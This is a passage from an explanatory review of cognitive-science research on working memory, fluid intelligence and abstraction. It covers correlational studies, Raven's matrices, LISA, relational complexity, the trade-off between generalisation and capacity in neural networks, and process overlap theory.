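Unlike people, the programs also started with a verbal description of every cell and the possible kinds of rule, so they only had to recognise which rules applied. Mitchell's objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine, that someone else had decided how to describe the situation, applies here too. A later program by Lovett and Forbus (2017) matched the average American adult on a 60-puzzle version of the test. In their analysis, puzzles were harder when the solver had to describe them more abstractly or revise a first description in a complicated way. Mekik, Sun and Dai, in *An integrative model of human response processes in Raven's Matrices*, include persistence, along with strategy and working-memory capacity, among the things that affect performance. A low score can therefore have several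 causes besides a small working memory.

### How strongly working memory and reasoning correlate

A stronger reason to believe that working memory is central is that it correlates so highly with reasoning. Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, gave reasoning tests and working-memory tasks to four groups of 723, 412, 415 and 594 people. They estimated the correlation between the two abilities at 0.80 to 0.90. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* gives an example of the memory tasks. A person sees the letters H, N and C, is told to move each one forward four places in the alphabet, and has to answer L, R and G. Counting forward is easy, but the person must remember L while working on N, and both L and R while working on C.

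Later estimates vary widely. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined the results of 86 samples and arrived at 0.48. Their critics published two reanalyses in the same year. One covered 14 data sets with more than 3,100 young adults and found a median of 0.72, and the other put the figure at 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, so the disagreement is larger than it looks:

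| Estimate | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and colleagues | 0.48 | 23% |
| Reanalysis of 14 data sets | 0.72 | 52% |
| Second reanalysis | 0.85 | 72% |
| Kyllonen and Christal | 0.80–0.90 | 64–81% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what the researchers correlated. Ackerman and colleagues used correlations between pairs of individual tests, and no test measures only one ability. In operation span, a common working-memory task, people check sums such as "4 + 3 = 7" and remember a letter that follows each one. Their scores depend partly on their arithmetic skill and on any tricks they know for remembering letters. The higher estimates come from studies in which people took several tests of each ability and researchers used statistics to extract what the tests had in common, which removes most of the influence of any one task.

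If working-memory capacity and fluid intelligence have a true correlation of 0.72, and a test of each correlates at 0.7 with the ability it measures, then scores on the two tests will correlate at only about 0.35 (0.7 × 0.72 × 0.7), provided nothing else links them. Real results are similar. In *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*, Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014) gave 126 people Raven's test and four memory tasks. Scores on one task, operation span, correlated with Raven's scores at 0.36, while the average of all four tasks correlated at 0.56.

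The higher figures are therefore better estimates of how the abilities themselves are related. But they depend on which tasks count as tests of working memory. Adding four to H, N and C requires applying a rule to new material. Many reasoning tests require something similar, so some of the correlation may come from this overlap.

Even the highest estimates of the correlation between working memory and reasoning do not show that they are identical. Kyllonen and Christal found that reasoning correlated comparatively highly with general knowledge, while working memory correlated comparatively highly with processing speed. The correlation between the two abilities also does not establish its cause. Working memory might limit reasoning, some third ability might limit both, or the tests might draw on many overlapping processes with no single common cause, as process overlap theory holds.

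### Whether storage limits reasoning

The simplest causal explanation, which psychologists call the capacity hypothesis, is that people with more working memory capacity can hold more rules, goals and partial results, and so solve harder problems. If it is right, capacity should matter little for a puzzle with one rule and a lot for a puzzle with four, so the correlation between capacity and success should grow with the number of rule tokens.

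One team tested this prediction with 311 undergraduates. They excluded six who had not finished one of the memory tasks and 49 who had done no better than chance on it, which left 256. That task was a version of the coloured-squares test used to estimate *k*, the number of squares a viewer holds. Here two to eight squares (*N*) appeared for a fifth of a second, and after a blank interval of 0.9 seconds the viewer had to judge whether any square in the whole display had changed colour. If *h* is the share of changes that the viewer detects and *f* the share of unchanged displays that the viewer wrongly calls changed, the correction for guessing becomes

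*k* = *N*(*h* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

The average *k* was 3.28. The students also did two complex span tasks, which combine remembering with other work. One was operation span, and the other asked them to judge whether patterns were symmetrical while remembering the positions of red squares. Finally, they had ten minutes for 18 of the Raven's puzzles. The researchers sorted 17 of these by number of rules, using the scheme of Carpenter and colleagues, and correlated success on each puzzle with the memory scores:

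| Rules in the puzzle | Correlation with *k* | Correlation with complex span |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

These figures are corrected for differences in how much the scores varied. All the correlations are small, as expected when the outcome is success or failure on a single puzzle. They do not grow with the number of rules, and none of the differences within a column is statistically significant. Puzzles with more rules were harder, however, so the number of rules was a meaningful measure. The researchers concluded that there is little evidence that working-memory capacity causes differences in fluid intelligence. Several earlier studies had also failed to find the predicted increase.

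Little and colleagues did find that the correlation between working memory and success rose from the early, easy puzzles to the late, hard ones. They argue that earlier studies missed this increase because those studies measured working memory with a single task. In their simulations, the correlations for individual puzzles looked flat when the overall correlation was about 0.3, and sloped upward more steeply as the overall correlation increased. When they reanalyzed their own data using operation span as the single task, the slope was no longer significant.

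This explains why a weak measure could hide the effect, but it also makes the effect less informative. Nearly everyone solves the first few puzzles, so success on them cannot correlate much with anything. If a trait correlates strongly with the total score, that correlation must come from the later puzzles. Little and colleagues describe the increase as a necessary consequence of these two facts. Attention control, or any other trait that correlates strongly enough with the total score, would produce the same increase.

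Their second analysis is better evidence for the capacity hypothesis. They used a model of the odds of success, which is less distorted when nearly everyone gets a puzzle right, and found that working memory still mattered more as the number of rules increased. In the fitted model, a person who scored one unit higher on working memory had about 1.8 times the odds of solving a one-rule puzzle and nearly three times the odds of solving a four-rule puzzle. (One unit is an average of one standard deviation on each of the four tasks.)

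The two studies have different strengths. Little and colleagues used a broader measure of working memory and all 36 of the harder Raven's puzzles, although their analysis of rules covered only the puzzles that Carpenter and colleagues had classified. The study that found no increase had twice as many people and measured storage more directly, but it included only two puzzles with a single rule. At most, its result is evidence against the idea that working memory helps by holding more rules at once. Working memory could still affect reasoning in a way that matters equally for easy and hard puzzles.

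### Attention control instead of storage

The psychologist Randall Engle attributes the link between working memory and reasoning to attention control. In *Working memory, short-term memory, and general fluid intelligence*, he and his co-authors proposed that working-memory capacity and fluid intelligence both depend on how well a person can keep something in mind despite interference or distraction. In a memory task, a person with good attention control keeps the current list separate from earlier ones. In a matrix puzzle, the same person can drop a rule that has failed and try another without drifting back to the first. On this account, a larger memory store would not by itself make anyone a better reasoner.

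This could explain why the correlation is sometimes flat. If every puzzle requires a person to stay on task and drop bad ideas, attention control should help with all of them. But a defender of storage could reply that puzzles with more rules also contain more distractions, because the solver has to ignore several features while working on one. Attention control should then matter more on harder puzzles too. Unless Engle's theory specifies how much attention each puzzle requires, it fits both a flat correlation and a rising one.

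Separating storage from attention is also difficult in practice. In *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, Unsworth and Engle reviewed the experiments, reanalysed important data sets, and concluded that simple and complex span tasks largely measure the same basic processes. Psychologists had long assumed that simple span tasks, in which people just repeat a list, measure storage, and that complex span tasks measure storage plus attention. But even repeating a list takes some resistance to interference, so subtracting a simple span score from a complex one does not give a pure measure of attention. Another proposal is that working memory and reasoning both involve building and updating temporary bindings, such as which letter currently goes with which position. This process does not fit neatly under either storage or attention.

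The neuroscientist John Duncan has studied how people organise their attention. In his earlier experiments, some participants understood an instruction but failed to act on part of it. These lapses correlated with fluid intelligence at up to about 0.6, even though the tasks were simple. Duncan and his colleagues interpret the lapses as a failure to build and maintain a mental program from the instructions.

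In 2017, Duncan and colleagues tested whether matrix puzzles are hard because people must hold and combine information or because they must split the puzzle into parts. They designed puzzles that placed very little demand on memory or speed and were trivial for anyone who dealt with one feature at a time. People with low fluid intelligence still did poorly, but they did far better when the layout of the puzzle separated the parts for them.

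If the problem had been a shortage of storage, reducing the demand on memory should have been enough to help. The participants could apparently handle each part but did not isolate it on their own. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, found that all of their students solved puzzles piece by piece. As the number of rules rose from one to three, the students scanned the rows more often (about 7, 11 and 25 times), while each comparison between a pair of cells stayed about the same length. They concluded that everyone breaks problems into parts, and that people differ in how well they manage the resulting goals. But their students were all of relatively high ability, and among a broader range of people, splitting the problem turned out to be a major source of differences.

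Duncan's result favours attention over storage, but it also makes attention harder to distinguish from abstraction. To find the rule for shapes in the puzzle above, a person has to consider the shapes and disregard the lines. This takes attention control, but it is also abstraction, because the person represents what matters and leaves out the rest. If this step limits fluid intelligence, the result fits both the attention account and the abstraction account.

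### Training and brain damage

Experiments that change working memory can provide better evidence about causes than correlations do. If a small working memory holds reasoning back, enlarging it should make people better at reasoning. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people reasoned better after training on the dual n-back task, in which a person follows a stream of sounds and positions and responds whenever a sound or position matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The report attracted great interest because psychologists had generally found fluid intelligence hard to raise.

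The result did not hold up well. Trainees who expect to become smarter may try harder on the second intelligence test, and anyone may improve just from having taken the first. A fair trial therefore needs a comparison group that trains just as hard on something else. Thomas Redick and colleagues ran such a trial, in which the comparison group trained on a visual search task. People who trained on the n-back task became much better at it but showed no corresponding gain in intelligence. Reviews that combined many trials also found no convincing evidence of a gain in fluid intelligence when the comparison group had also trained.

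These failures weaken the case for raising intelligence by training working memory, but they do not show that working memory has no influence on reasoning. Training may teach people how to do a particular task without enlarging their working memory or improving their control of attention. Someone who learns a good method for the n-back task should not be expected to improve at matrix puzzles, where the method is useless. To test whether working memory influences reasoning, researchers would need to find a treatment that improves performance on a wide range of unfamiliar working-memory tasks, then check whether reasoning also improves.

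Some people with brain damage have lost most of their short-term memory for speech. One such patient, known as P.V., could repeat only two or three spoken digits, yet had normal general intelligence. Her case suggests that reasoning does not depend on how many spoken items a person can hold in memory.

But the damage in such cases is narrow. P.V. had lost much of what Baddeley and Hitch call the store for sounds, but she could still hold images in mind, and nothing suggested that she had lost general control of her attention. Her case shows that a person can reason normally with a very small verbal store, not that anyone could reason without working memory. It also counts against using digit span, the easiest measure to take, to gauge the capacity that matters for intelligence.

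### Chimpanzees and the human difference

If working memory is the core of intelligence, one might expect humans to have much more of it than other apes. The most famous evidence that they don't comes from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught him to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version of the task, white squares covered the numerals after about a fifth of a second. With five numerals, Ayumu got the order right about 80 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as university students did.

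Ayumu's result gives no reason to think that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, though many people took it that way. Ayumu had practised the task extensively and the students had not, and two people whom Alan Silberberg and David Kearns later trained on it matched his performance. The comparison does suggest that chimpanzees can come close to us in holding the positions of several items after a glance, much as the macaque that Carruthers describes could recall three positions. If so, the size of this brief visual store cannot explain why people do algebra and chimpanzees do not. The task also demands little manipulation, because the player only has to touch the positions in a familiar order.

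Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that the human advantage is quantitative. They propose that evolution increased a general capacity, which they define as the amount of information the mind can store and pass between its subsystems in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human uniqueness to a single special ability such as language, understanding other minds or relational reasoning, because each theory fails to explain what humans do in the other domains and the theories cannot all be right about which ability matters.

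They draw three predictions from this. First, other species should have some success at every ability that supposedly makes humans unique. Second, humans should do better on basic measures of memory and learning. Third, small increases in capacity should sometimes lead to new kinds of behaviour.

For the first prediction, they review evidence that other primates can follow a gaze, imitate, cooperate and reason about what others see or want. Differences from humans tend to appear as tasks become more complex. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to complete one or two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned to complete all three. The apes that passed Gentner's tests of relational matching also fit this pattern, since they had the ability to a lesser degree. But partial success is weak evidence, because we would also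 expect it if humans had a special ability that built on something simpler in their ancestors.

Matrix puzzles can illustrate the third prediction. A solver can discover that the number of dots increases along a row by comparing two cells at a time, but has to consider all three cells together to discover that the third is the sum of the first two. A mind that could relate only two things at once might solve every puzzle of the first kind but none of the second, however long it worked. With room for one more item, it could learn a new class of rules. To an observer, this would look like a new faculty, although only the size of its working memory had changed.

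Cantlon and Piantadosi also offer a biological mechanism. Brain cells form over a longer period before birth in humans than in other primates, which gives us more neurons in the cortex. Across species, the number of cortical neurons predicts performance on tasks such as suppressing an impulse. Crows and their relatives perform about as well as many primates, and Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to a similar density of neurons. They see no comparable evidence of special circuits for language or relational reasoning. But more neurons could improve many abilities at once, so we can't conclude from their number alone that the flow of information is the crucial one.

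Their theory only partly supports the working-memory view. "Information capacity" covers learning, attention and long-term memory as well as working memory, so a brain could gain much more of it while still holding only a few separate items at a time. Ayumu's performance is therefore less of a problem for their theory than for the view that intelligence depends on the number of items held. The breadth of the idea also makes it harder to test, because better performance on almost any task could count as a sign of greater capacity.

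Cantlon and Piantadosi say they make no argument about differences within a species. Capacity could explain a difference between two species while explaining almost none of the difference between members of one species. In the study of 256 undergraduates, most people held between about two and a half and four squares in memory. Suppose that learning a certain kind of rule requires holding two things at once. Nearly all of the students could do that, so differences in their reasoning would have to come from something else, such as attention control. In a species that could hold only one thing, no member could learn the rule.

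The reverse is possible too, if humans and chimpanzees have equal working memory and differ because of language. So the high correlations that Kyllonen and Christal found do not support Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, and the failed training trials do not refute it. A better test would give humans and other apes equal practice on tasks that differ only in how many relations they must consider at once. If the other apes matched humans on tasks with one relation and fell behind only as the number grew, that would be evidence for a difference in capacity. If they fell behind even with one relation, the difference would more likely be in relational thought itself.

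## The case that abstraction and narrow working memory belong together

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, proposed a way to count the relations an ape or a person must consider at once, which lets experimenters vary that number. On their theory, complex analogies need more working memory than simple ones, so we need not choose between abstraction and working memory as the core of intelligence. But the theory does not explain why working memory should be small. Frankland and colleagues make a bolder and logically independent claim, that people can hold so little in mind because they generalise so well.

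### Counting what a person must relate at once

Halford and colleagues measure the difficulty of a mental step by the number of variables a person has to relate in it. If someone's choice of restaurant depends only on how much money they have, the step relates two variables, money and restaurant. Suppose the importance of the occasion also matters, but matters more to someone with plenty of money. The person now has to consider money and importance together, so the step relates three variables. If hunger also makes them extravagant, except when they are really poor, the step relates four. Halford and colleagues conclude from experiments that adults can relate at most about four variables in one step, though they call this limit soft.

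This limit concerns processing rather than storage. A person adding 79 and 86 stores a partial result while working on the tens, but has to process the 9 and the 6 together to get their sum. Likewise, most readers could repeat the nine-word sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." But to understand it (the man saw the girl, who met the boy, who slept), they have to work out the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two at nearly the same time.

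People can get around the limit by splitting a problem into steps. For example, if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The question is hard to answer all at once. But the day before yesterday was two days ago, and five days after that is three days from now. If that is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. People can also treat several variables as one. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver can treat it as a single number when judging the distance needed to brake. The driver can't tell from that number alone how speed depends on distance and time.

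The theory also makes predictions about children. Phillips, in *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks*, describes children under five as limited to relations between two things. When told that Tom is taller than Ann and Ann is taller than Bea, they have great difficulty working out that Tom is taller than Bea, because they have to combine two relations into an order of three people.

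Counting variables in this way could explain why, in the study of 256 undergraduates, working-memory capacity mattered no more for puzzles with four rules than for puzzles with one. A solver who finds the rules one at a time takes more steps on a four-rule puzzle but doesn't have to relate more variables in any one step.

However, the count depends on how a person does the task, and two people may do it differently. Halford and colleagues accept that they need evidence about the strategy people use. Without it, a defender could explain away any surprising result by supposing that people had split the problem. Phillips himself warned that the lack of a formal analysis of which relations a task involves threatened to undermine the theory.

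### How LISA keeps roles apart

LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a computer model by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, suggests why a brain might find it hard to relate many things at once. In "the dog chases the cat", the dog fills the role of chaser and the cat fills the role of chased. If the units for both animals and both roles fired at once, the network could not distinguish this scene from one in which the cat chases the dog. So LISA fires the units for "dog" and "chaser" together, then those for "cat" and "chased", and keeps alternating between the two pairs.

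To draw an analogy, LISA activates a statement about one situation, and the activity spreads through shared features to the other situation. The units for "chaser", for example, tend to activate whatever is doing the chasing there. LISA strengthens the links between elements that are active at the same moment, and these links become the mapping.

Each pair of role and filler has to fire at a separate time, and only a few pairs can fire before the first has to fire again. Hummel and Holyoak put the limit at roughly four to six pairs, which is enough for two or three simple statements. Three statements from Rutherford's analogy already take six pairs: the sun attracts the planet, the sun is heavier than the planet, and the planet revolves around the sun. LISA therefore has to map a larger analogy a few statements at a time, and it may map them incorrectly if it groups the wrong ones together.

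These models give good reason to think that analogy needs some working memory, because nobody can match roles without keeping track of what fills them. But a small working memory has no benefit in either model, and a larger one would be better. In LISA, the limit is a side effect of using timing to keep the pairs of roles and fillers apart. Halford and colleagues describe networks that instead have a unit for every combination of elements. With ten units for the relation and ten for each thing it relates, a relation between two things takes 1,000 units (10³) and a relation between four takes 100,000 (10⁵). Each additional thing multiplies the number of units by ten, but a system with enough hardware could handle a fifth or a sixth.

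### Why codes that generalise are easy to confuse

Frankland and colleagues disagree, arguing that a mind with fixed resources can process more things at once only by giving up some of its ability to generalise.

The argument starts with learning. In a world of ten colours and ten positions, a mind could learn a separate code for each pair, such as "red at top left", which would take 100 codes. It could also learn the colours and positions separately and combine them, which takes only 20. If objects also come in ten shapes, the numbers become 1,000 and 30. Reusable codes also take less experience to learn. A learner who sees coloured objects at random, one at a time, will need about 520 of them on average to see all hundred pairs, but only about 30 to see all ten colours. With reusable codes, the learner can also represent a red object at top left without ever having seen one.

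Codes generalise further when similar things have similar codes. Someone who knows that red berries are poisonous should be wary of orange ones, and perhaps less wary of blue ones.

The second step is that such codes are easy to confuse. A blue object at top left and a blue object at bottom right share the code for blue, and the codes for red and orange are so alike that a little noise could turn one into the other. Frankland and colleagues measure the risk by the number of bits in which two codes differ. If a mind has 1,000 bits with which to represent one of the hundred coloured positions, the two most similar codes can differ by at most about this much:

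| How the mind assigns codes | Smallest difference, in bits | Errors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate code for each pair | 500 | 249 |
| Half the bits for colour and half for position | 277 | 138 |
| The same, with similar codes for neighbouring values | 55 | 27 |

The last column follows from the one before it, because a damaged code is still closest to its original as long as fewer than half of the bits that distinguish it from any other code have flipped. Frankland and colleagues compare reusable codes with the Singleton bound, a loose upper limit that would allow the hundred separate codes to differ by about 994 bits. Strings of zeros and ones cannot reach that limit, because a hundred of them cannot all differ from one another in much more than half of their places. The comparison therefore exaggerates the loss from reuse, though the loss is still large.

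Third, confusion grows quickly with the number of items. Suppose a display contains four objects with different colours and positions, and the mind records only which colours and positions are present. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair them. For seven objects there are 5,040. Binding each colour to its position removes this ambiguity, but the codes remain just as similar, and the mind could mistake each added object for the others.

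Frankland and colleagues simulated this with items that each had two features, already bound together, with 256 possible values per feature. They tested the model on similarity, which meant picking the item closer to a new value, and on identification, which meant finding a stored item from one of its features. When the codes hardly overlapped, the model could distinguish 256 items, or 8 bits of information. As the overlap increased, performance on the similarity test at first improved, but identification fell to a limit of about 3 bits, or eight items, regardless of how many items there were.

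### A proof of the trade-off

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, proved that a simplified version of this trade-off must occur. In their simplest case, two things count as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and the mind cannot tell how similar they are beyond that. Let *b* be the share of all possible things that count as similar to a given one, and assume that this share is the same everywhere. With two items in memory, the chance of picking the one closer to a new item is ½ + *b* − *b*². With *n* items in memory, the chance of correctly identifying one of them is

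(1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) / (*nb*).

This formula comes from counting rivals. If *j* of the other items also count as similar to the right one, the mind has to guess among *j* + 1, and the formula averages over how many rivals there are likely to be. It gives these results:

| Share that counts as similar (*b*) | Similarity test, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | 4 items | 7 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
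| 0.01 | 51% | over 99% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% | 68% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 28% |

A mind in the top row can identify its memories almost perfectly but does hardly better than chance at judging what a new thing is like. A mind in the bottom row judges similarity as well as this simple rule allows but makes many mistakes with only four items. Nurisso and colleagues found similar patterns in trained neural networks, including models that process both images and text.

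The proof assumes that the mind cannot compare distant things precisely. Frankland and colleagues acknowledge that there would be no trade-off without noise, because a mind could then detect even the faintest similarity while keeping its codes almost entirely distinct. They discovered by accident that even the tiny errors from a computer's rounding are enough, when the trade-off appeared in an earlier version of their simulation that had no deliberate noise. They conclude that no physical system could be precise enough to escape the trade-off, but they leave the supporting analyses to a later version of their draft.

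### What the model reproduces

Frankland and colleagues also built a neural network to test whether the trade-off leads to the limits psychologists observe. Its codes for features such as colour and position resemble those of grid cells, brain cells that fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves. To remember a display, the network strengthens the connections between units that are active together, which links each colour to its position. To recall a colour, it starts from the position and updates its units repeatedly until they settle.

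They applied the network to the three kinds of task that had puzzled George Miller. When it had to detect whether a coloured square had changed, it was nearly perfect with up to three or four squares and much worse with more. When it had to label tones by pitch, it conveyed about 2.5 bits, the limit Miller had noted in people, and spacing the tones further apart helped very little. When it had to report the number of objects in a display, it made almost no mistakes with up to three and took more updates to settle as the number rose, much as people can see three objects at a glance but need longer for more.

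The result for tones is the most surprising, because we would expect widely spaced tones to be easier to tell apart. In *A tradeoff between generalization and perceptual capacity in recurrent neural networks*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues traced the same effect in a network to its rescaling of each input relative to the others in the same setting. Rescaling helped the network apply a relation to unfamiliar inputs, because it makes 2, 4 and 6 look much like 20, 40 and 60. But it also removed the benefit of wider spacing.

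One network reproduces the limits in all three tasks, which supports the theory. But its designers already knew the human results, and a model can match behaviour without working as the brain does. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Frankland, Webb and Jonathan Cohen of Princeton University each co-wrote all three works on the trade-off.

### Practice, and doing two things at once

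If reusable codes cause the limit, people should be able to relax it by learning dedicated codes for combinations they meet often. Frankland and colleagues explain chunks this way. An American reader has a dedicated code for FBI, which is unlikely to be confused with the code for CIA even though both contain an I. Such codes take time to learn and help only with the combinations they stand for. This would explain why training on the n-back task failed to improve reasoning, although other theories can explain that too.

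A mind can also avoid confusion by attending to one object at a time, though this takes longer. The trade-off therefore limits how much a mind can process at once, not how much it can store, so even a system with a huge memory could be subject to it.

Sebastian Musslick, Cohen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between tasks. Suppose a person has to name the colour of one object and the shape of another. Both tasks use the same codes for speech but require different words, so the person can't do both at once. Separate codes for each task would remove the conflict, but the person would have to learn everything twice. In Frankland and colleagues' account of this work, networks that learn several related tasks come to use the same codes for different tasks. They then learn new tasks faster but become much worse at doing several at once, and making the network larger hardly helps.

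Sharing codes between tasks may still be sensible. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) models an ideal agent that chooses between shared and separate codes to maximise reward. Over a wide range of conditions, the agent chose shared codes, which are quicker to learn, although separate codes would eventually have let it do more tasks at once. An agent that practises one set of tasks for long enough has more reason to separate their codes. People seem to do this as they become skilled, which is why an experienced driver can talk while driving and a learner often can't.

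### Whether a bottleneck helps learning

On Frankland and colleagues' account, a narrow working memory is a drawback that comes with generalising and has no benefit of its own. Others have suggested that the narrowness itself helps. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, some with clauses inside other clauses. The network failed to learn the grammar when he gave it the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple ones. It also succeeded with the full range when he wiped its memory every few words at first, then gradually less often. Elman called this "starting small" and suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language.

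Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to reproduce the benefit in simulations they published in 1999. Their networks learned well from complex sentences from the start. Starting small became a hindrance as they made the language more like English by restricting which words could sensibly go together. Even if Elman's result had held up, it would be a reason for memory to start small and grow, but would not explain why adults can hold so little.

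The evidence is better for a different sort of restriction. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes networks in which only relations between objects can pass from perception to reasoning. The reasoning part therefore receives the same input from pictures of a dog, a cat and a dog as from pictures of a plane, a car and a plane, because both follow the pattern ABA. One of these networks, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, keeps what it perceives separate from the symbols it reasons with. When a new object resembles an earlier one, the network retrieves the symbol stored with the earlier object, but the reasoning part never receives the picture.

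This network could learn a relational pattern from as few as four examples, while standard networks needed thousands. In one test, the researchers trained the network on 5 of 100 objects and tested it on the other 95. It applied the rule well to the new objects, while the standard networks did not. It also learned to count somewhat as children do, mastering the first few numbers gradually and learning to count higher rapidly once it could count to five.

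The relational bottleneck is therefore good evidence that discarding information can help a learner abstract. But it restricts the kind of information that passes through, not the number of objects. The Compositional Relation Network, which Webb and colleagues also describe, compares every pair of objects at once (45 pairs for ten objects) and still learns relational patterns quickly.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) makes a related case about behaviour. Its model favours simple strategies because simplicity helps it learn what different tasks have in common. A second pathway can bypass this constraint when a task needs a more elaborate strategy. This constraint is also on complexity, so it gives no reason for working memory to hold only a few items.

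The limit might instead come from learning. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) trained a transformer on a task that required tracking several symbols at once. The transformer could always access everything it had seen, so it had no fixed limit on storage. The task still became harder to learn as the number of symbols increased, even though the sequences stayed equally complex on the surface. They suggest that human working memory may be small because it is hard to learn to manage a larger one. This is a plausible alternative to the trade-off, although more training may still make it possible to manage a larger one.

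### Other explanations of the limit

Psychologists debated the cause of the limit long before anyone proposed this trade-off, and most of their theories fall into three groups. According to decay theories, memories fade within seconds unless a person refreshes them. If a memory lasts two seconds and someone can silently repeat three words a second, they can remember about six words. Resource theories attribute the limit to a fixed supply of something, such as attention, that a person has to divide among items. This supply may come in a few slots or be continuously divisible, in which case people remember each item less precisely as the number of items grows. According to interference theories, the limit arises because memories disrupt one another, not because they fade or a resource runs out.

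Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, compared these explanations against a common set of findings. They rejected decay, at least for verbal material, and judged a resource theory possible but hard to reconcile with several findings. Interference fit the findings best, although it also had problems. They left out the correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence because all three theories explain it the same way.

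The trade-off account is a kind of interference theory that also gives a reason why the brain tolerates so much interference. It fits Oberauer's finding that errors in recalling a list are mostly mix-ups between its words. But it also depends on resources, because Frankland and colleagues hold the length of the codes fixed, and a mind with longer codes could tolerate more overlap. They regard theories about limited precision as complementary to their own.

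Some of the evidence fits both this account and Halford and colleagues' account. Frankland and colleagues mention a sentence much like the one about the boy, the girl and the man, and attribute the difficulty to interference between similar parts of the sentence, whereas Halford and colleagues attribute it to the number of roles the reader has to fill at once. One could test this by using less similar nouns in the same roles, provided the reader still couldn't tell from the nouns alone who did what. If the sentence became much easier, interference would be the better explanation.

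### Whether the trade-off predicts four

People with more working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence. This counts against the trade-off, because if people generalise well at the expense of capacity, those who reason best should hold the fewest items in mind.

But the two abilities can trade off within one mind and still correlate positively across people. A house buyer has to choose between size and location, but rich buyers can have more of both. Similarly, some brains may be less noisy than others, and Nurisso and colleagues show that noise impairs both abilities. In the bottom row of the table above, noise a tenth as strong as a real match lowers both scores for two items from 75 to about 70 percent. The correlation across people is therefore poor evidence for or against the trade-off.

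The number itself is a more serious problem. Frankland and colleagues summarise their theory in a formula,

*R*ᵏ × *P* ∝ *c*,

where *R* measures how efficiently a mind represents the world and *P* how many things it can process at once. The formula implies that *P* falls as *R* rises. It does not fix the values of *k* and *c*, so it cannot say where *P* ends up. Nurisso and colleagues' formula describes a gradual decline in which nothing special happens at four, and almost any capacity is possible with a suitable value of *b*.

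The simulations give different capacity limits. The network does well with three or four coloured squares, but its 2.5 bits for tones correspond to between five and six items, and the 3-bit ceiling in the simpler simulation corresponds to eight. Miller's "seven, plus or minus two" covers most of this range, but it is too loose to explain why adults hold three to five separate items.

The network's capacity also depends on its size. According to a standard result, such a network can store about 0.14 unrelated patterns per unit before its memories break down, so 30 units could hold about four patterns and 300 units about forty. These figures are lower when the patterns are similar. Frankland and colleagues get a small capacity partly because they use compact codes, with only as many units as the features require. They justify the fixed length by pointing out that a person cannot lengthen a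 code in the moment it takes to see a new display. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why evolution or childhood learning did not produce longer codes. One possible reason is that longer codes use more energy, but then the limit of four would result from the brain's limited energy supply.

The other accounts in this section do not derive the number from the demands of abstraction either. Halford and colleagues infer it from experiments, and Hummel and Holyoak infer it from the timing of neurons. The trade-off is a good reason to expect that a mind that generalises and is not perfectly precise can process only a limited number of new and similar things at once. A system with longer codes or less noise could have a much higher limit and generalise just as well.

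## The case that general intelligence has no single core

Mental tests can correlate with one another, and even produce a strong *g* factor, when no single ability contributes to all of them. This weakens an argument made by advocates of analogy and advocates of working memory, who each reason that an ability correlated with good performance on so many tests must be close to the core of intelligence.

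### How tests can correlate without a common cause

Suppose the mind has three independent processes, A, B and C, so that a person's skill at one doesn't predict their skill at the others. A vocabulary test draws on A and B, a map-reading test on B and C, and an arithmetic test on A and C. If each score is the sum of its two processes, and people vary equally in all three, any two tests share one process and correlate at 0.5. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find one general factor, even though no process contributes to all three tests. That factor would account for half of the differences between people on each test, which is about what *g* accounts for in real data.

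A mind with one general process, plus a separate one for each test, could produce exactly the same correlations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916. He proposed that each test draws on a sample from a large pool of independent processes, and that two tests correlate to the extent that their samples overlap. Kovacs and Conway, in *Process Overlap Theory*, cite mathematical work showing that no statistical method can distinguish his account from one with a single general ability. They also mention a third possibility, that abilities help one another grow. Reading, for example, builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

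Since the correlations cannot settle the matter, Kovacs and Conway look at other evidence. Brain damage can ruin one skill, such as defining words, and leave another, such as mentally rotating shapes, intact. This could not happen if both skills used the same general ability. Average scores have also risen at different rates on different tests. They rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation on Raven's matrices, but by two or three points in half a century on tests of vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A defender of general ability can reply that these gains reflect changes only in the specific abilities that each test also requires. Kovacs and Conway accept that this reply is possible but find the evidence from brain damage harder to dismiss.

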